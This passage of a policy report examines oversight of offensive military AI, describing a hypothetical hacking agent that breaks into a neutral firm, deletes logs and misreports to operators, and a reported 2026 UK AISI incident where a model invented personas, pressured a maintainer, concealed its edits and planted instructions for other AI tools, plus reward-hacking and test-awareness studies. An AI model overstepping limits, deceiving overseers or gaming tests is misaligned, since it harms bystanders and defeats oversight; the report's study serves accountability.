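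Critics and supporters disagree about the change. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn towards caution, partly in response to evidence of "rogue behavior" by advanced models. They are making different comparisons. Klare compares the memorandum with Trump's first AI policies, which had few restraints, and by that standard its testing requirements are an improvement. Compared with the framework it replaced, the memorandum gives the public much less detail.

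The new governance policy could restore some of that detail. NSPM-11 requires the policy to stay as close as is appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies, which must test high-impact AI before they use it and monitor it afterwards. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect the memorandum's principles to become contract terms as well (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). A contractor could then lose money if someone could show that the AI it delivered doesn't follow its operators' intent.

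#### The bar on remote changes by vendors

The memorandum also forbids agencies to rely on AI that a company could disable, degrade or block, and it forbids companies to make material changes to the AI without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes military sense, because a commander can't depend on a weapon that its manufacturer, or an enemy who broke into the manufacturer's systems, might switch off in the middle of a battle.

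The rule has mixed effects on the search for misalignment. Suppose a company finds that its public model sometimes reports success on tasks it never finished. The company can correct the public version right away, but the classified copy will keep the fault until officials approve the change. But the company has to tell the government what it wants to change, so officials should at least learn of the problem. The memorandum does not require a company to report a fault it has no plan to fix.

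The rule also makes it harder to rely on OpenAI's promise to keep control of its filters and monitoring software. If a change to those filters counts as a material modification of the system, OpenAI now needs permission to make it. It also couldn't stop a model it believed was dangerous unless the government agreed.

Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can make exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. A company that only reports a fault shouldn't be at risk under these terms, but after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, some may be reluctant to report one.

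### The classified benchmark

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, requires federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any licence or compulsory approval.

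The benchmark measures a model's skill, not its obedience, so a highly capable model that follows every instruction would exceed the threshold while a much weaker one that ignores its instructions would not. The result is still of some use for alignment oversight, because officials can learn from it which models could do the most harm if misaligned. But this depends on the model showing its full ability, which a scheming model might not do.

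The order also applies too early to catch most problems with offensive AI. Officials see a commercial model before its wider release, and the order doesn't require anyone to repeat the benchmark after the military adapts the model. A model that a government laboratory built for itself would have no commercial developer to volunteer it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis for members of Congress, identifies further gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The analysis also describes a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, including alignment with human values, towards security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. A programme that keeps intruders out well may have no one assigned to check the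 model itself for misalignment.

CAISI has only a small role in this arrangement, since the order names its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a body to consult. The order therefore does not replace the information the public lost when the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. According to the Congressional Research Service, CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI had published its assessments by choice, and no law required it to continue when the administration wanted it to stop.

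### The defence authorisation acts

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing its AI models. A team led by the department's chief AI officer must finish the framework by June 1, 2027. The framework must cover testing procedures, documentation of how developers built each model, and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028, and brief the defence committees within 30 days of finishing.

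A system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it is part of, or affects, an information system whose failure would do serious harm. GenAI.mil, with 1.3 million users, meets the first condition, but a hacking agent run by a team of 40 would not, even if it could shut down a country's power grid. The definition also leaves out systems still in research or testing, the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real companies.

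Small offensive systems could still benefit from the framework. Its guidelines must cover all models the department is considering, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. It must also set out how the Pentagon can use other agencies' assessments, which could include CAISI's tests. But only major systems have a deadline for assessment.

Other sections deal with parts of the problem:

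- Section 1513 concerns physical security and cybersecurity in the AI that the Pentagon buys, as LawAI, a research group on AI law, explains. This should make models harder to steal or tamper with, but it won't show whether an untouched model is misaligned.
- Section 1534 creates a task force to set common requirements for AI sandboxes, the isolated environments in which people can train and test models, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Better isolation might have prevented the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.
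- Section 1535 sets up a committee on the future of military AI, which had to exist by April 2026 and must meet every quarter. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) tells it to study where AI is heading, what risks it brings and what adversaries are doing. The deputy defense secretary must report its findings to the defence committees by January 31, 2027, according to Harper (2025).

The act has separate sections for the intelligence agencies, which Instruction 3600.03 does not cover. Section 6602 requires each agency to track the safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness of its AI, whether bought or built. Section 6603 requires testing standards for common uses of AI, with stricter standards for riskier uses. Lawfare lists both among the act's main safety provisions. Both could cover an NSA hacking agent, but much depends on whether the agencies treat hacking as a "common" use.

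None of these sections creates a duty to report AI incidents, but a draft of the next defence act would. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, published in May 2026, would set up a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The programme would cover development and testing as well as use in the field, so it could include a break-in like the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another section would extend the policy on autonomous weapons to AI that "materially" influences decisions about force, which might include targeting software.

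The Senate has its own version, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in the summer. The House incident programme would be the most useful addition to the existing rules, especially if it required quick reports and counted unexpected behaviour as an incident even when it did no damage. It would still be internal unless Congress gave someone outside the Pentagon a right to see the reports.

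### Civilian law

Civilian AI laws mostly exclude military work. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and this exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence. It also lets governments exempt other national security work if that work respects international law and human rights.

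The word "exclusively" limits the European exemption. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the European public must still follow the act for that model, even if an army uses it too. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the act, its maker must test it and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties can reveal faults in a commercial model that a secret weapon is built on, but they do not give the Commission access to the weapon.

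California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, comes closer to naming misalignment than any of the federal rules. Developers of the most capable models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

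Little of this would apply to classified work. The law counts deception only when a model deceives its developer, so deceiving a military operator might not count. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company can also remove material from its published safety documents to protect national security, though it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

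Federal secrecy rules would hinder reporting even where the California law did apply. An engineer who learned of an incident on a classified network couldn't describe it to a state emergency official unless the federal government permitted that official to hear it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but doesn't solve this problem. Both laws apply to developers, so an Army unit that built its own model would have no duty to report to either state.

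The state laws may still help indirectly. If the public version of a model deceives its developer in the same way, the company may have to report that to California. The report would help military users if someone passed it on to them and they realised it applied to their own system.

### One break-in and who hears about it

Suppose Army Cyber Command sends an AI agent, running on an adapted commercial model, to disable a server on an enemy's military network. The agent can't get in directly, so it breaks into the network of a shipping company in a neutral country and reaches the server from there. It then deletes the company's logs and tells its operators only that it disabled the server. Three weeks later, a military evaluator reviewing data from the operation discovers the break-in at the shipping company.

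The evaluator was checking the agent because Instruction 3600.03 requires continuing evaluation. The evidence goes into a military repository, and the official in charge of the Army's cyber testing decides whether the agent needs another test. The incident might appear in the yearly summary that goes to the operational test office and Michael's office, although the instruction doesn't specifically require the summary to include unexpected behaviour. If a commander had waived the test for collateral damage before the attack, the summary would have to cover the waiver and its consequences, so those offices would be more likely to learn of the incident.

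The defence committees have probably already heard about the attack through the 48-hour notice, but nobody knew about the shipping company when the Pentagon sent it. Officials could still mention the second break-in at the next quarterly briefing on cyber operations.

Section 1533 doesn't require an assessment, because fewer than 500 people use the agent. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to the agent. Under NSPM-11, the commander is accountable for keeping the agent within the law, but any duty to report the incident would have to come from the new governance policy or the classified annex. Executive Order 14409 doesn't help either, because the benchmark measured only how well the original model could hack.

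The company that made the model may have engineers with security clearances who work with the Army and could learn that the Army's agent deleted logs to hide a mistake. They can't tell colleagues without clearances, even though the public version of the model might do the same thing. California law probably doesn't require a report, because the agent deceived its operators rather than its developer and nobody died. The EU's AI Act exempts the agent because it is a military system.

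The shipping company may notice the break-in and call the police. It will see that a skilled intruder removed the evidence, and will most likely suspect criminals or a foreign state. It has no reason to suspect an AI agent disobeying the US Army. The clearest evidence of misalignment therefore stays in the military repository unless someone in the Pentagon decides to pass it on.

If the NSA had run the same agent to gather intelligence, even that repository might not have received a report of the incident. The agency would follow its own testing procedures and whatever standards emerge from section 6603. The intelligence committees could ask about the incident, but only after someone at the NSA had found it and decided it was worth reporting to them.

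## Whether building AI for attack makes misalignment likelier or harder to see

An agent that breaks into a neutral shipping company and deletes the evidence would evade most existing rules. How much that matters depends on how often agents built for attack do such things and whether the people monitoring them could distinguish a break-in they didn't order from the ones they did.

CNAS argued in March 2026 that misalignment may be more likely in national security settings, partly because war presents many situations that were absent from a model's training, and an enemy will deliberately create more. In the coin experiment, the fault appeared only when the researchers moved the coin. An opponent who learned which cue an agent actually follows would set up as many situations as possible that trigger such faults.

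Military work also demands conduct that developers usually train models to avoid. Developers aim for models that are helpful, honest and harmless, but a military model may have to withhold facts from users without clearances, deceive an enemy and help to use force. It must do these things only where somebody has authorised them, and must not start treating its own side the same way. CNAS also suggests, more speculatively, that a military model might turn on its operators because its training data includes a great many stories in which military AI does so.

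Unfamiliar situations and hostile opponents make a hidden fault more likely to surface, but they don't cause it. Of these reasons, only the demand for authorised deception and force (and perhaps the stories) suggests that offensive work could itself make a model misaligned. CNAS says there has been only limited research on whether military settings change how models behave, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other questions.

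### How one bad habit spreads

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

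A control experiment is more relevant to offensive AI. The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but with the user saying they needed it for a computer security class. That copy did not become misaligned. The misalignment seems to have come from learning to betray a user, since writing the same dangerous code on request did not produce it. A military dataset in which operators request attack code and the model supplies it looks more like the security class.

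The experiment has clear limits. It measured answers to questions instead of actions, the researchers picked questions that showed the effect well, and the size of the effect varied a good deal between models. The researchers also trained a copy that, like Anthropic's models, seemed normal until a hidden trigger appeared.

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *From Shortcuts to Sabotage*, came closer to how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the task, such as by making a program report that it passed its tests. The researchers showed a model documents describing such cheats, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened on tests unrelated to cheating. When they asked it to work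 on the code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage that code in 12 per cent of runs.

According to CNAS, ordinary safety training then made the model look aligned on prompts like those used in that training, but it stayed misaligned on other tasks. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the wider misconduct mostly did not appear, apparently because the model no longer learned to treat its cheating as breaking rules.

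Together with the security class, this is decent evidence against the idea that training for attack must corrupt a model. Harmful acts seem to spread to other behavior much less when trainers openly permit them than when the same acts go against the trainers' wishes. But permission covers only what the trainers meant to reward. Suppose an exercise gives an agent a point for each file it steals from a mock enemy server, and the scoring software doesn't check how the agent got in. An agent that goes through a bystander's machine scores as much as one that follows its orders, and may score faster. Thousands of rounds of such training could teach an agent to ignore limits on targets.

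Nobody has published a test of a model that an armed force or intelligence agency trained for real attacks. The two experiments also used ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers in both set out to produce the problem.

### Models in simulated wars

Other studies put models in charge of countries in simulations. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes one that ran five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, through simulated invasions and cyberattacks. All five escalated by a statistically significant amount, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. A study of twelve newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, found that some launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands, including models with more reasoning ability.

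The first study is weak evidence of misalignment. A model that escalates when nobody has told it not to may simply have poor judgement, as many human players of war games do. Disobeying a supervisor is much more direct evidence. But all of these models are old, they were playing heads of government instead of hacking, and a model faces no consequences for choosing the dramatic option in a written scenario. The studies are a good reason to keep models away from nuclear decisions, but they provide little evidence about how an agent would behave when ordered to disable one server.

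### The July 2026 incident in Britain

The most useful evidence comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. The system was running a routine hacking exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking.

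AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a real project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people, and planted instructions where other people's AI coding tools might follow them. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

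AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself. Luck and ordinary caution also reduced the risk of harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it in a sealed environment. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agent to leave real people alone. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it could have succeeded by permitted means. The most troubling detail is that it edited the posts. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated separately, its models never tried to conceal what they had done.

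### What the replays showed

An agent on a long task regularly summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident for AISI, starting from the summary written just before the malicious submission. They removed wording that described the maintainer as a made-up "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulator with no internet connection, and separately asked it what it thought of the plan.

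With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It attacked anyway in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also wrote a section into the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but five other models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would hurt real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

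Mythos 5 gave poor excuses for concluding that the maintainer was fake. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, and every one supported that conclusion. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of fiction, although that was the correct year. It also argued that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger, because no proper exercise would have it attack one.

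That last argument would be especially dangerous in a weapon. An agent could similarly reason that its commander would never order an attack on a hospital, so the hospital network in front of it must be a decoy. Its own rules would restrain it less as its trust in its commander's good conduct grew.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. Anthropic examined its own training after the separate break-ins and found similar reasoning there, but reports that this reasoning did not become more common as training went on and that no single cause explained it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the conduct in the British case "a severe form of dishonesty".

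To see whether the incident was a fluke, the AISI researchers also wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and gave them to eight models. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
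|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Under 10% |

A low score doesn't always mean a model stopped for ethical reasons. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier, or if they were more capable.

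These results are hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had published before the incident. In its system card for Mythos 5, the report on its tests of the new model, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In a revision dated June 25, a month before the incident, it described the alignment risk as "very low". The difference between the two models may be smaller than the table suggests, because Opus 4.8 ran out of memory for the task in 153 of its 200 runs. Even so, Anthropic has acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in its own incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation.

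### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. CNAS reports that in some alignment tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this recognition, so some of its good conduct depended on recognising that it was being tested.

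A model that can tell when it is being tested may fail far more often in real use than in tests. Suppose it disobeys orders in 1 per cent of the runs it takes for tests and 20 per cent of the others. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 2.9 per cent. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real runs for tests, its failure rate in real use will be about 19 per cent.

The same doubt applies to the better scores of Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the AISI exercises, while the newer models considered this much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause of the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence that extra alignment training reduces biased reasoning, but AISI can't rule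 out that the newer models scored better because they recognised the test.

A classified network could reduce this problem. Its testers have records of real operations and enemy systems, and can build exercises from them. Secrecy also keeps the tests out of models' training data. Realistic tests seem achievable, since *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a test set-up that no tested model could reliably tell from real use.

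It could also make the opposite mistake more common, in which a model takes real life for a test. Military hackers train on copies of enemy networks, so a real enemy network will look like one of those copies to an agent trained the same way. Mythos 5 did its damage after deciding that real people were part of a test. The error seems rare in ordinary work. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found models suspecting a test in only 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. Nobody has published a figure for agents that conduct attacks.

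The more closely an exercise resembles a real operation, the harder it is for an agent to behave well only during tests. But an agent that has dealt with thousands of convincing simulated strangers may treat a real one as simulated too.

### Telling a fault from the mission

An AI agent built to attack is harder to monitor than other agents, even if it behaves no worse. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) lists behaviors that testers should treat as signs that an agent is scheming, including disabling oversight, gaining secret access to restricted tools and lying about its own actions. A hacking agent does much the same things to the enemy as part of its job.

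Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and five of them break its orders. If the agent is doing office work, perhaps 20 of its legitimate actions also look like break-ins or lies, so a supervisor who reads every suspicious action has 25 to check and finds all five. If it is carrying out an attack, 3,000 legitimate actions might look that way, and the supervisor would have to check 3,005 to find the same five.

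Some safeguards that work for companies would be useless for military AI built to attack. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents, but a military unit would have to turn such classifiers off because they would also block its mission. Anthropic's new live monitors also caught the behaviour reliably, and they might be easier to adapt, provided somebody gave them an exact list of permitted targets. Monitors that rely on the agent's written reasoning are less promising, since they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in.

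### The same inquiry in secret

AISI is part of a government, and it used its own staff and equipment to find the problem. This supports the view that the state can check itself. AISI could have carried out much of its inquiry inside a secret programme, but not all of it.

| Step | Could a secret programme have done it? |
|---|---|
| Security staff noticed strange traffic | Yes in a test, but in a real attack, hidden traffic to other people's systems is normal |
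| The team stopped every run and searched the logs | Yes |
| AISI warned GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and the people the agent had contacted | Hardly, since a warning could expose the operation |
| Researchers replayed the run with altered evidence | Yes, with access to the model's full reasoning and staff who know the method |
| They compared eight models from two companies | Perhaps, if both companies agreed |
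| The developer made its own analysis | Only through employees with clearances |
| AISI gave the transcripts to METR for an independent review | Only if the reviewers had clearances |
| AISI and Anthropic published what they found | No |

Most of the steps that explained the model's behaviour could have taken place in secret, but a secret programme would have found it harder to warn victims and get a second opinion. The disagreement over why newer models did better exists because two organisations with different interests studied the same runs and published their views. A hacking unit that tested its own agent might have settled on the more flattering explanation without noticing the other. Such a unit's main task is to get into enemy networks, whereas AISI's is to find out what can go wrong with a model.

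Openness didn't guarantee independent testing either. AISI depends on the companies for access to their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing.

### Reasons to doubt the worry

Isolation is the simplest protection. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. A secret laboratory probably isolates its systems better than AISI did, so training and testing an agent there may be safer than in the open. This protection ends when the operation begins, because the agent then needs a route to the enemy's network, and that route may also lead to other networks.

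Clear orders help too. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. When the company reran the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Military operations usually come with a list of targets, so a military agent may get better guidance than these models did. But such guidance can't be relied on, because Mythos 5 still attacked in three of the 25 runs in which it was explicitly told not to.

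Newer models attacked less often, but only among Anthropic's. In Anthropic's own simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's newer models attacked more often in the AISI exercises, with the rate rising from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra usually stated that its results were fabricated, so it might behave better in a real attack. Either way, the Pentagon has moved most of its classified work to other companies' models, so Anthropic's progress gives it little reassurance.

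Contrived tests may exaggerate the danger. Each AISI exercise began by telling the model about earlier failed attempts, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the scenario wasn't real. An assistant that drafts memos will rarely face such conditions. A hacking agent might face them often, though, because breaking into a well-defended enemy server is nearly impossible, the agent's operators will have turned the filters off, and the permitted routes may all be closed.

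Agents have also pressured people in real-world use. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI broad permissions for personal use, that offered code to a widely used programming project. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. The agent was not built for attack, so the case makes the AISI incident look less contrived, but it also makes it harder to blame such behaviour on building AI for attack.

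## How secret programmes have policed their own dangers

Secret hacking agents are too new to have much of a track record, but secret weapons programmes have one going back to the 1940s. Insiders in some of those programmes found a grave danger and dealt with it on their own, while insiders in others missed it, hid it or left it alone for years. The record is patchy, and a bomb is very different from an AI model, but little better evidence exists on whether people in a closed programme catch their own worst mistakes.

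### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb asked whether it might set fire to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei collide so hard that they fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread around the world.

Only a few people with access to the project could assess whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they did so by calculation. Edward Teller and two colleagues at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote up a version of the calculation in 1946. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. It would lose energy because hot electrons radiate, and air is so transparent that most of the radiation escapes. Where the physicists didn't know a number,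 they chose a value that made ignition more likely, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very easily. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then planned could have produced in enough air.

The reviewers were colleagues on the same project. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, later said physicists had ruled out ignition before the first test in July 1945, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Teller and the other two were a little less certain, and recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who didn't specialise in nuclear physics, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. His objection reached the general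 in charge of the Manhattan Project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

A scientist outside the weapons programme raised the alarm again in a magazine in 1975. Four years later, two physicists from the Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed the insiders' 1945 conclusion with a new calculation, published in an open journal. They found that burning the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with about 20 times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

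This is a strong case for letting a secret programme check itself, but the conditions were unusually good. A mistake would have killed the people doing the calculation along with everyone else, and they could work out a limit from well-understood physical laws before exploding anything. Nobody can calculate such a limit for a neural network. AI developers can copy the method more easily than the result. They can assume the worst about whatever they don't know and check whether any safety margin remains.

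### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos did worse with Castle Bravo, a US hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had wrongly expected only one to add much to the explosion. Within hours, fallout reached inhabited atolls, some more than 100 miles away, and overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation.

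*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that eleven days before the test, the designers warned its leaders that the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. They didn't expect this, but thought the safety plans should allow for it. The leaders' policy was to protect people against the highest possible yield and equipment against the most likely one. William Ogle, who ran the scientific group, assumed an even higher limit when deciding how far away aircraft should stay, which may have saved lives. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and a Pentagon agency, so this is an insiders' history, though they cite the original records in detail.

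The more important error was about fallout. After an earlier hydrogen bomb test in 1952, researchers could account for only about 5 per cent of the radioactive debris. Many thought the rest was trapped in the stratosphere and would come down slowly, after losing most of its radioactivity. The planners didn't rely completely on this theory. They kept a rule about wind direction that two officers wanted to relax, and they enlarged the danger area. But they based their forecast on a column of debris 15 miles wide. A later bomb in the same series, with less than half of Bravo's yield, produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that Bravo would have contaminated the inhabited islands even at its predicted yield.

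In July 1953 Harold Plank, an insider who had directed the aircraft that sampled the 1952 cloud, had reported possible fallout from the part of the cloud in the stratosphere. The planners considered this more an academic question than a safety problem, because they calculated that particles from that height would take over 12 hours to land and would be much less dangerous by then. Plank made the point while criticising a secret report, so few scientists outside the programme could have taken it up.

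The first public explanation was also wrong. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed a shift in the wind. In April the test's commanders told the commission that the forecast had been nearly right, and their weather officers complained internally that Strauss had made them look bad. By then the crew of a Japanese fishing boat had come home with radiation sickness, and the test had become an international scandal.

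Bravo's planners handled a known uncertainty fairly well but a mistaken assumption badly. They had failed to find 95 per cent of the debris from a 1952 test and took this as a sign that the missing debris was harmless. A hacking unit could make the same mistake if it found no misconduct in an AI agent's logs and concluded that there hadn't been any. More reviewers might have questioned the planners' assumption, but outsiders could easily have made the same error because there was very little data on explosions of this size.

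### Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. The laboratory's staff were in a position to work out the cause, but the city's doctors didn't know what the laboratory made, which probably delayed treatment.

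Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. But the pathologists who had examined the dead kept some notes and tissue samples. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed survivors and victims' families and mapped where people had been when they inhaled the spores. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Meselson had earlier found the meat story plausible, so the concealment had misled even a capable outside expert.

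The public still doesn't know exactly which safeguard failed. A former deputy head of the programme later said that workers had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it, but this was a second-hand account.

Sverdlovsk is much better evidence that insiders may hide accidents than that they fail to notice them. A cover-up may be especially likely when the truth would expose something else, and the Soviet government couldn't admit to the leak without admitting that it had broken the treaty. The United States has courts, a free press and an elected legislature, which make a cover-up on that scale harder. But American officials could face a similar choice if warning the victim of a stray hacking agent meant exposing a secret operation.

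### Races against rivals who weren't racing

Soviet leaders broke the treaty partly because they believed the United States was secretly breaking it too, although President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in 1969. Secrecy can keep officials from correcting a false belief about a rival, much as it can keep them from correcting a fault in a weapon, and they may then accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. The United States made this kind of mistake at least twice.

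Scientists such as Leo Szilard, who drafted Albert Einstein's 1939 letter of warning to President Roosevelt, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. In June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale effort, largely because a bomb would take too long to affect the war, but the scientists in America carried on as if in a race. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and resigned. Officials threatened to deport him to stop him from telling colleagues why. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard to limit the bomb's use, but it never reached President Truman.

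Secrecy doesn't fully explain why the other scientists stayed. By Rotblat's later account, they had much the same information about Germany as he did, yet none of them resigned. After years of work, they wanted to see whether the bomb would explode, and many hoped it would shorten the war with Japan.

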